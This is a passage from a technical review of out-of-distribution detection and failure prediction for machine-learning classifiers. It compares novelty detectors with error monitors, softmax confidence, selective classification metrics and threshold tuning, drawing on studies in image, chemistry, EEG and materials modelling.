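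A second test concerned features that are present but buried among irrelevant ones. The researchers found the main directions in which the combined familiar and unfamiliar features vary, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of the textures and the iNaturalist images significantly worse. Engineers would therefore have to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing the directions.

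Detectors that use confidence can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a lamp on it, and networks are less confident about how to label them. The AUROC for separating these familiar images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Networks were also about as confident about unfamiliar striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models and the three sets of unfamiliar images, confidence had an average miss rate of 66.5 percent, and energy was not much better.

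Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of the argument for classifiers trained on a single domain, such as X-rays. They assume that whatever marks an image as an X-ray is independent of the diagnosis. If a network then keeps only the information it needs for its labels, its features contain nothing about whether an image is an X-ray. Real networks discard less information than this. They report that detectors for models trained on medical images failed to flag 53 percent of handwritten digits, which is poor for such an obvious difference but well below the 95 percent that the theorem would imply.

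Features from a general-purpose network, trained on varied images and not trained further, had the opposite weakness. They missed only 0.9 percent of images from other domains, but 79.7 percent of new classes within the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use the general network as a first filter and the classifier's own features as a second. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) instead uses a general network as a teacher while the classifier trains. For one network design, this cut the average miss rate of the Mahalanobis distance on other domains from 26 to 14 percent. The paper describes detecting new classes within the domain as "largely unsolved".

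### Larger models, ensembles and extra examples

Larger models trained on more varied data do better, as one would expect if they learn more features. For the smallest network that Li and colleagues tested, confidence missed 83 percent of ImageNet-OOD images. For DINOv2, a very large model trained on images from across the internet, confidence missed 56 percent, and the highest raw score used alone missed 45 percent. Even on DINOv2's features, the linear classifier given the true labels fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse.

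Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This is one way to estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, and would vanish with unlimited familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their example, a model of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made the model's uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

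That model had only one adjustable layer on top of fixed features, so plenty of data left it with little freedom. Networks trained in full have much more freedom. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained on over a million images still disagreed roughly three times as often on objects in unusual settings as on ordinary photographs. The objection shows that disagreement doesn't measure novelty in principle, but not that it is useless at the amounts of data engineers have.

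Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs is a more direct remedy. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a varied set of outlier images, it became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but not handwritten digits. However, it became more than 10 percent less accurate at recognizing familiar objects whose appearance had changed, and people would usually want the network to keep working in those cases.

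Adding a label for "other" has a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly labelled bottles and cans "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Modelling the images themselves

A generative model does not depend on labels. It learns to estimate the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, and a detector can reject any input whose density, or likelihood, is too low. One type, the normalising flow, converts an image by reversible steps into numbers that should follow a bell curve. It then calculates the density of those numbers and corrects for how much the steps stretched or squeezed the space. For example, if the flow converts a single number x into z = 2x, the density at x = 0.5 is the height of the bell curve at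 z = 1, which is 0.24, multiplied by the stretch of 2, or 0.48.

Likelihoods from deep generative models can fail badly at detecting novelty, even though they seem well suited to the task. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. The researchers suggest that the models captured low-level pixel statistics instead of what the images show.

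Even a perfect model of the familiar data can be a poor detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs are drawn from an identical curve centred on 2. The true density of the familiar data is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so a detector based on it scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly centred the familiar data far below 0 would score larger numbers as more unfamiliar and would reach 0.92, the best possible.

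A detector of unfamiliar inputs should measure a likelihood ratio, the density of an input x among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that this ratio is the principled basis for detection, not merely a patch for methods that use density alone. But computing the numerator requires a model of unfamiliar inputs, which engineers seldom have.

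Density also depends on how people record the data. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere. If someone records x² instead, the density is 5 where x² is 0.01 and about 0.5 where x² is 0.99, so a detector based on density would rate larger values as more unusual. The same could happen to photographs stored on a different brightness scale.

Some researchers prefer to measure how typical an input is, but someone still has to decide which differences from typical inputs matter. If an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, the density is highest at the point where every number is 0, but random inputs are almost always about 55 units away from that point. A detector that checks this distance would reject the point, while one that checks the average of the 3,072 numbers would accept it, because an average of 0 is normal.

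The same tension appears in real models. Li and colleagues took the bell curves that the Mahalanobis method fits to a network's features and gradually replaced their covariance with a cruder one. The curves fitted familiar images less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. In another of their tests, a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, detected the iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed to detect the textures. When they added noise to photographs of textures, the model could often restore them accurately, although it had never been trained on such pictures.

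### Is the information missing, or just hard to find?

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), the most direct published response to Li and colleagues, describes its findings as complementary to theirs. It shows that some dramatic detector failures are caused by faults in the tests. One detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but both the network's training data and the detector's own data included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

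In 19 settings of the corrected tests, a linear classifier given the true labels still outperformed every detector without them, reaching an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. So in most of these settings, the network's responses contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the detectors could not identify which part of the responses was relevant.

A harder test from September supports the same conclusion. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from ImageNet that show none of its 1,000 labelled classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". They tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, and the best combination missed 64.4 percent of the images. Older tests are much easier. On a set of plant photographs, the best detector for one of the same classifiers missed only 1.2 percent. A classifier's features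 can therefore be very good for detecting some unfamiliar inputs, even though nobody trained it for this.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with words. With these models, a detector can compare an image with the familiar labels and with a list of other names, and reject the image if the other names fit too well. When the list contained the correct names of the unfamiliar things, the best model missed 6 percent of them. When a language model had suggested the names in advance, it missed about 51 percent. These results weaken the claim that the information is irretrievably lost, at least for large models, but support the point that a detector needs information about which unfamiliar things to look for.

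### Unfamiliar, or likely to be wrong?

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that newer detectors respond more strongly to changes in appearance than to new kinds of object, even when the images are about equally far from the training data. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network's answer stayed the same, but the photograph's rank on two detectors fell by nearly 40 percent. An engineer who wanted to know only whether the answer was right would consider rejecting the photograph a false alarm.

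A detector's acceptance of an input can be equally ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty missed about 95 percent of sentence pairs written about image captions, a source the model hadn't trained on. These misses are failures by the definition of out-of-distribution. But the task and the three possible answers were the same as in training, so accepting the model's answer did no harm wherever it judged a pair correctly.

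Low confidence is more directly connected with error than with the source of an image. If a classifier's confidence is well calibrated on familiar images, it mislabels about 40 percent of those it labels with a confidence of 0.6. No such rule connects confidence with where an image came from. The photograph of a desk and a lamp is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but the network may well have chosen a label that people would mark as wrong. Unusual features are a less direct warning of error. They mean that the network is combining patterns in a way it rarely did in training, which may make its answer unreliable whether or not the image shows anything new.

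## Does recognising unfamiliar inputs catch a model's errors?

Engineers add a monitor to stop wrong outputs before they do harm. A novelty detector can do this only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs coincide. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that they don't coincide closely enough for safety-critical work. They see out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a stand-in for the real task, out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, and argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it separates wrong outputs from correct ones. Dario and colleagues, who adopt the distinction for their runway detector, call novelty at best a rough proxy for error.

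### Where does the familiar end?

One difficulty is that "in-distribution" has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues progressively brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs. A network labelled 93.7 percent of the originals correctly, 80.4 percent at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2 percent at 3 and 37.9 percent at 4. These figures don't identify a point where the images stop being familiar. If engineers count the images at factor 2 as out-of-distribution, the monitor is supposed to reject all of them, even though the network labels four out of five correctly. At factor 4, one picture of a dog is so washed out that it is debatable whether it still shows a dog.

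In practice, researchers count the test images that belong with the training data as in-distribution and choose other images to serve as out-of-distribution. But some of the in-distribution test images are unfamiliar too. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 images without a valid label from ImageNet's own validation set, whose images a detector is supposed to accept in standard tests.

New kinds of object also vary in how much they differ from the old ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded images by how much they differed from the familiar ones in kind and in appearance. It reports that most detectors had an AUROC almost 40 percent higher on the most different kinds of object than on the least different. A detector's result therefore depends heavily on which images the testers chose.

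Guérin and colleagues consider one unambiguous definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below an agreed threshold. This definition could help engineers notice a system's performance declining over time. But it applies to whole sets, and a monitor has to accept or reject one image at a time. For a single image, it is much clearer whether the model's answer is right than whether the image is OOD, provided that someone knows the true answer.

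### A perfect novelty detector

A sharper definition would not solve the whole problem. Even a detector that rejects every OOD input and accepts every in-distribution one would miss some errors. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so if the brightened copies count as OOD, the detector rejects 10,000 copies and accepts 10,000 originals, including about 630 that the network gets wrong. The detector's recall and precision for errors can then be calculated from the accuracies above.

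| Brightness factor | Errors on the brightened copies | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |

At factor 3, for example, the detector catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors but also rejects 5,520 correct answers, even though it distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly in all three rows.

Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a much larger scale. They used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of house numbers. For each one they prepared nine OOD datasets. Three contained unknown classes, three contained images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks. They tested two networks on each of the 27 OOD datasets. They knew where every image came from, so they could fill in a perfect novelty detector's decisions without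 having to build the detector.

For unknown classes, precision was always 1, because a network cannot correctly classify something it has no label for. But median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these experiments more than 7 percent of the network's errors went undetected, all of them on familiar images. Precision and recall were both lower for changes in appearance and for adversarial attacks.

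The figure of 0.93 depends on the mix of images in the test. If a network is right on 93 percent of familiar images, and half of the images it receives belong to unknown classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.07), or 93 percent, of its errors. If only one image in a hundred belongs to an unknown class, the detector catches 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.07), or 13 percent, because nearly all the errors are on familiar images. Many working systems probably encounter unknown classes much less often than the networks in these tests did. If so, the published figure overstates how well novelty detection would catch their errors.

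### How the target changes the ranking

The monitors that are best at recognising unfamiliar inputs are not always the best at catching errors, so researchers cannot rely on novelty as a target when choosing between them. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across all 54 combinations of dataset and network, and the results differed between the two targets. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out for novelty. The benefit of ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing a score, was also easier to see when errors were the target.

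Yang and colleagues found that whether a network's confidence or its highest raw score worked better depended on the task. Averaged over 13 networks, the raw score was slightly better at separating ImageNet images from images of the unknown classes in ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.798 for confidence. Confidence was better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.841, even though every image of an unknown class counted as a wrong answer.

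The two detectors, raw score and confidence, ranked the unknown classes almost identically. They differed on familiar images that the network had mislabelled, which the raw score tended to rank as more trustworthy than confidence did. This improved the raw score's result on the novelty test, because those images are in-distribution, but it also means the raw score would let more errors through as a safety monitor.

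Whether a monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors also affects how engineers should build it. Every training image is familiar by definition, so a novelty detector should learn from all of them. A monitor for errors need not treat an image as an example of safe input if the network gets it wrong even after training on it. One network in the study mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images tend to have unusual features, so a box drawn around all the images of a class must be larger to include them. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, the average recall of a simple box monitor rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Its average precision stayed at 0.68, although a statistical test detected a slight loss. The gain is small, and the original box monitor already excluded such images, but leaving them out takes almost no extra work.

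### The same pictures, two networks

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose nearly the same target, which they call model-specific OOD detection. Under their definition, a monitor should reject an input exactly when the deployed classifier would get it wrong. To show why the model matters, they tested two networks on images of familiar things with an unfamiliar appearance. One was trained on ImageNet in the usual way, and the other was a version of CLIP, a model trained on a very varied collection of images and text. The table gives the share of images each network labelled correctly.

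| Images | Standard network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected much as ImageNet's were | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| Art and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| Photographs chosen because a network had mislabelled them | 0.0% | 22.8% |

A monitor that rejected all the art would discard correct answers on 36 percent of the images with the standard network, 61 percent with CLIP and 88 percent with the largest version of CLIP in the study. A monitor that accepted all the art would let through errors on the remaining 64, 39 and 12 percent. A novelty detector therefore discards more correct answers when the model copes better with unfamiliar conditions.

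A defender of novelty detection could reasonably argue that art was familiar to CLIP, since Averly and Chao attribute most of CLIP's robustness to its diverse training data. But if familiarity depends on the training data, novelty is harder to use as a target, because engineers who download such a model seldom know what that data contained, though they can still test whether the model's answers are right.

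### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. They call a model's competence envelope its applicability domain, meaning the region where it "makes predictions with a given reliability". The OECD includes such a domain among its principles for validating these models.

Chemists can define a model's applicability domain by a molecule's distance from the training molecules, which is a novelty measure, or by the model's confidence. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches on ten datasets with six types of classifier. The novelty measures included the average distance to the five nearest training molecules. For every type of classifier, all the confidence measures ranked ahead of all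 the novelty measures.

One dataset records whether each of 6,512 molecules causes mutations in the Ames test, a standard laboratory test. The researchers measured how well models could rank the molecules from surely harmless to surely harmful, with doubtful cases in the middle. By their calculation, a random measure of doubt would still give one of the models an AUROC of 0.80, and a perfect measure would give 0.96. Confidence gave 0.87, nearly half of the possible improvement over chance, while the best novelty measure gave 0.81, less than a tenth of it.

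Suppose a model calls a molecule harmful if some measurement is above 5, and the training molecules have values between 2 and 8. A new molecule with a value of 12 is far from the training data, but it is also far from the cutoff, so the model may well be right. A molecule with a value of 5.1 has many close neighbours in the training data, but it is almost equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A novelty measure rejects the molecule at 12 and accepts the one at 5.1, while a confidence measure does the reverse. Klingspohn and colleagues point out that novelty measures ignore the labels of the training molecules, the most useful information for predicting errors. They add that distances are hard to interpret when each molecule is described by hundreds of numbers.

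However, the model's confidence about the molecule at 12 is justified only if the pattern continues beyond 8. The study did little to test this, because for most datasets the researchers split the molecules randomly into training and test sets, so the test molecules came from the same source as the training ones. The results are strong evidence about ordinary errors, but much weaker evidence about errors on a new family of compounds.

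More recent work suggests that distance from the training data does matter. *ToxLens* (2026) divides test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the closest training molecule. The average AUROC of its toxicity predictions was 0.86 in the most similar group and 0.77 in the least similar. The calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.13, so the model's confidence also became less reliable with distance. The trend was uneven, with the AUROC ranging from 0.71 to 0.96 for one type of toxicity but changing only modestly for the Ames test. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model of materials, whose predictions and error bars both became less reliable with distance.

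The connection was much weaker in a large test from November. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, trained networks to predict properties of materials, such as stiffness, while leaving out one kind of material at a time, such as carbides or cubic crystals. They then tested whether 15 detectors could recognise the missing kind. Over 264 combinations of property, network and missing kind, the best detector had an average AUROC of only 0.531. But the networks' predictions were worse on the missing kind in only 153 of the 264 cases, so in the other 111 even a perfect detector would have had no extra error to catch.

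When the predictions did get worse, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better the larger the increase in error. Yu and colleagues also used the detectors to decide which predictions to discard. Depending on the detector, this closed between 14 and 37 percent of the gap between discarding at random and discarding the worst predictions first. Unfamiliarity was therefore a weak guide to error.

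Detectors can also miss a harmful change. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a shift in computer code that substantially reduced the performance of models trained on code. On classification tasks, no detector recognised the shifted code with an AUROC above 0.59.

### The case for novelty detection

Novelty is a good thing to detect when the main danger is inputs from classes the model wasn't trained on. The model's answer to any such input is wrong, so rejecting it is never a false alarm. An unfamiliar input may be worth investigating even if the model's answer was right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that an alarm can prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe.

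Engineers can also build and test a novelty detector without knowing any correct answers, as long as they know where the inputs came from. Measuring how well a monitor catches errors requires labels. Guérin and colleagues consider this measurement easy because research datasets come with labels, but a hospital with a new type of scanner would need specialists to label its images first. The errors engineers have already collected come only from conditions they thought to test. Engineers can compute a model's confidence without labelled errors too, but they need such errors to check that the confidence is reliable.

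Recognising unfamiliar inputs has a third use, as a precaution when the model's own signals can't be trusted. *PROFIS* presents a method for designing molecules that act on a chosen biological target. The method searches for molecules that maximise a classifier's confidence. This search can find molecules that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, so high confidence is poor evidence that a result is good. The method therefore separately checks how far each molecule is from the training molecules.

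*QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) also requires a separate check, which tests whether a molecule is close enough to the training data of a model that predicts whether molecules have a smell. The check still allows discoveries, since about a quarter of the 18,992 candidate molecules passed it but were not very similar to anything in two large catalogues of known compounds.

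The best recent evidence for novelty detection comes from medicine. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) studied models that classify EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The tasks included telling normal recordings from abnormal ones and recognising dementia and milder cognitive impairment. The researchers altered recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as swapping channels, changing the sampling rate or filtering out some frequencies.

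Detectors based on the classifier's own outputs mostly missed these changes. Detectors based on a generative model trained on recordings without diagnoses did considerably better, especially when the changes were large. Both kinds helped predict the classifier's accuracy on the clinical tasks, and Bomatter and Gouk conclude that combining them gives a more robust safeguard. They regard recognising unfamiliar data and estimating a model's uncertainty as separate abilities that researchers often confuse. Li and colleagues similarly complain that researchers mistake uncertainty for novelty.

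The EEG example also shows a limit to judging a monitor one answer at a time. If a technician has swapped two electrodes, the classifier may still diagnose the first patient correctly. A monitor that raises an alarm has then rejected a correct answer, but the clinic would want the alarm because the fault will affect every patient until someone fixes it.

### From a target to a working monitor

Guérin and colleagues stress that OOD and OMS detection are ways of evaluating monitors, not different kinds of monitor. The same score, learned from the same training data, can serve for either. Their argument is convincing about what researchers should count when the purpose is to stop errors, but it gives little guidance on how to find those errors. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) makes the same criticism of Averly and Chao's definition, saying that it reveals the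 problems of existing methods but does not provide a solution.

*OODBench* (2026) describes a gradual shift in the field from detecting new classes to detecting failures. Detecting failures is still difficult. *TrustLoRA* (2025) notes that when familiar things change in appearance, a monitor has more trouble telling them from unknown ones.

One response is to look for signs of failure inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines "out-of-model-scope" to mean that an input fails to activate the meaningful internal features that the model's output depends on. In that case, the monitor should discard the output. It can check for this during a flight, when nobody can supply the true answer. But this definition makes model scope another proxy for correctness, because the output could still be wrong when the right features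 are present.

Engineers also have to choose a threshold. In their comparison of monitors, Guérin and colleagues gave each monitor that needed a threshold the one that worked best on the test data. Engineers could not do this for conditions they had never seen. In a follow-up, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues tried to choose thresholds more realistically. They tested 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor against nine threats, such as blur, new classes or a particular adversarial attack.

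The monitors did best when the researchers had tuned the threshold on familiar images and examples of the same threat. Tuning on familiar images and the other eight threats worked less well, and by one measure it was worse than using familiar images alone. This may be because the mixture contained both strange-looking images that the network labelled correctly and normal-looking ones that it got wrong, so no threshold suited them all. Even a monitor designed to catch errors therefore works better if engineers know something about the unfamiliar conditions it will face. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection, which they say researchers rarely do.

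## How well can failure itself be predicted?

A monitor that targets errors needs a score that is higher when the model is more likely to be right. Researchers have worked on such scores since 1957, when Chow studied character-reading machines that could decline to answer. A model that can decline, or abstain, is called a selective classifier.

### Answering less often

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier h with a score g. It answers h(x) if g(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

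Take again the classifier that gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, with a monitor that rejects 60 wrong answers and 60 correct ones. Coverage is 88 percent, and 40 of the 880 remaining answers are wrong, so abstaining cuts the risk from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. For a classifier with accuracy a, a perfect monitor lets no errors through at any coverage up to a, and gives an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. Here a is 90 percent, so a perfect monitor would have let no errors through at 88 percent coverage.

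The result depends on the threshold, so researchers often average the risk over all thresholds. Suppose the monitor accepts five answers one by one, starting with the one that has the highest score.

| Answers accepted | Newest answer | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | right | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | 40% |

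The average risk is about 20 percent. This average is called the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. If both errors were ranked last, it would be 13 percent, so poor ranking accounts for 7 points and the classifier's errors for the other 13.

AURC penalizes confident errors very heavily. If the wrong third answer had ranked first by confidence, the average would be 50 percent. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a replacement, AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Moving that answer to first place would raise AUGRC only from 16 to 24 percent.

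Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real and perfect scores to five sources. Some inputs are ambiguous even to an ideal classifier, the model may be too simple, the score may rank answers badly, and the sample is finite. The fifth source is a catch-all that includes changes in the data. Recalibrating the model's confidence is a popular remedy, but it does little to narrow the gap because it rarely changes the ranking.

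*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) gives an example in which an overconfident model's confidence scores detect errors as well as a calibrated model's. The two models give identical answers, but when an answer has a probability p of being right, the first reports a confidence of p and the second reports 0.9 + 0.1p. For an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right, the reported confidences are 0.30 and 0.93. In a simulation, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both had the same AUROC for detecting errors, 0.82, because they ranked the answers in the same order.

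### A baseline that is hard to beat

The score that takes the least compute is the classifier's own confidence, which is its largest softmax output. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared it with about a dozen alternatives in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), using six image collections that included wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. They tested the scores on new images from the same source, corrupted images, new varieties of familiar things, and entirely new classes.

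One alternative, ConfidNet, is a small network attached to the classifier. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, and a low prediction suggests that the classifier's answer is wrong. Its AURC was worse than that of softmax confidence on ordinary wildlife photographs (14.3 percent against 6.2 percent) but better on ordinary tissue slides (0.5 percent against 1.0 percent).

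No published method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet and two other methods that train a classifier or an added network to recognise failure did not generalise to more complex images or other kinds of change. Novelty detectors were best when the new images were obviously unrelated to the training data, but softmax was generally better when familiar things changed in appearance.

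Softmax confidence was the best common choice, but it could still perform poorly. On tissue slides from a new hospital, its AURC worsened from 1.0 to 14.3 percent for one type of network. Some of that increase came from the classifier making more errors, which no confidence score can prevent.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can weaken the baseline. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds a confidence of 0.99999999 to 1, so it can no longer rank that answer below one with a higher confidence. For one highly accurate network, the AUROC for errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. Some earlier studies may therefore have beaten a baseline that rounding had weakened.

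Bernhardt and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in medicine. They tested nine scores, including softmax confidence, on six image datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound scans. The test images came from the domains the models had trained on. No score consistently beat softmax confidence. Combining three networks made the diagnoses more accurate but did not consistently make the remaining errors easier to find.

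The monitors still had an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, so referring doubtful cases to a doctor would catch some errors. But on most collections they missed a large share of errors, even at a threshold that falsely flagged 20 percent of correct answers.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Softmax confidence is still the standard score for predicting failure, though newer methods have begun to improve on it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that more elaborate scores rarely detect errors better. It also cites a comparison on medical images from changed sources, in which no score was best throughout.

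*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether adding a distance in feature space to softmax confidence improves error detection. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, confidence alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, and distance alone with 0.822. Combining both with a third score gave 0.881, which is worse than confidence alone. These results come from a single training run on one dataset.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why combining a feature distance with softmax confidence tends to help less than hoped. Most feature distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which softmax confidence already captures. In the paper's tests, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was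 combined with softmax.

The paper's own method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the network's features vary most. It then compares what remains of an image's features with the remainders for correctly classified training images that have the same label, and measures the distance to the hundredth nearest. Finally, it converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles and combines them, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

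Measured by excess AURC, CANARY was at least as good as softmax alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed data, and the three exceptions were within the variation between runs. The gains were often small, and were largest on natural changes such as unusual photographs and artistic renditions. In two versions of one network, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the larger gain in the version where softmax had been weaker. CANARY therefore improves on softmax dependably but slightly, and softmax still supplies most of the information.

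### Can a monitor restore normal accuracy?

A good ranking doesn't guarantee that the accepted answers are accurate enough. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model was as accurate on the images it accepted from a new domain as it normally was on familiar ones. They gave each image an "incompetence score", such as its distance from the training images in feature space. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar validation images scored below it, and called the accepted inputs the competence region.

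In one task, a classifier trained on photographs, art and sketches had to label cartoons. It correctly labeled all nine of the lowest-scoring cartoons the researchers displayed, but only two of the nine highest-scoring ones.

The full study covered 32 tasks, nine classifiers and nine scores. The table gives medians for two of the scores. "Accuracy" is the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on the accepted new images and normal accuracy on familiar ones.

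| Images | Accuracy, feature distance | Accepted | Accuracy, softmax | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0 | 66% | −4 | 84% |
| Office and household objects | −13 | 82% | −12 | 84% |
| Photographs from four collections | −9 | 87% | −10 | 93% |
| Wildlife cameras at different sites | −8 | 37% | −38 | 85% |
| Six styles of picture | −6 | 85% | −8 | 94% |
| Car interiors | 0 | 28% | 0 | 60% |

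Rejecting high-scoring images nearly always raised accuracy, but it restored normal accuracy in only some of the tasks. On wildlife camera images, for example, rejecting by feature distance raised accuracy by a median of 32 points compared with classifying every image. But the model then classified only 37 percent of the images and was still 8 points below its normal accuracy. With softmax scores, it accepted far more images but made many more errors. Classifiers trained specifically to cope with new domains were no more accurate inside the competence region than ordinary ones.

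Müller and colleagues then tried a stricter threshold. They used familiar images to learn how the chance of an error rises with the score, and accepted a new image only if its estimated chance of error was no higher than the model's normal error rate. This restored normal accuracy in most cases when the score was based on features, but the model answered few images. It answered more when the score was based on the classifier's raw outputs, though accuracy often fell short of normal. In a few domains accuracy still dropped well below normal, presumably because the relation between score and error had changed. Müller and colleagues call the approach tentative.

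### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Engineers have to set the threshold before they know what will go wrong. Dang and colleagues' monitors worked best when the researchers had examples of the threat itself, but they also studied what to do without them. Part of the answer is to choose the right measure of success.

Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds that gave the highest F1 score, which combines recall and precision:

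F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected everything. To see why, suppose that 80 percent of the answers used for tuning are wrong because the engineers have added many difficult images. A monitor that rejects everything then has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.89, and a more discriminating monitor may not score higher.

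They tried duplicating examples of the rarer kind to make right and wrong answers about equally common. They also tried using the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0. Duplication produced cautious monitors that missed fewer errors, while the g-mean produced monitors that rejected fewer correct answers.

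Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary data alone, with the g-mean, when engineers don't know which threat to expect. This is possible because ordinary data still contain some errors. It gave a better balance than the common rule of accepting 95 percent of correct answers, which ignores how many errors the monitor lets through. Adding examples of the actual threat made no significant difference when they were mixed with examples of eight other threats, because the irrelevant examples outweighed them.

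### The same inputs, three different accuracies

All these thresholds depend on the score remaining related to error when conditions change. Engineers can usually collect plenty of new inputs, but labelling them is expensive, so it would help a great deal to be able to estimate the model's current accuracy from the unlabelled inputs alone.

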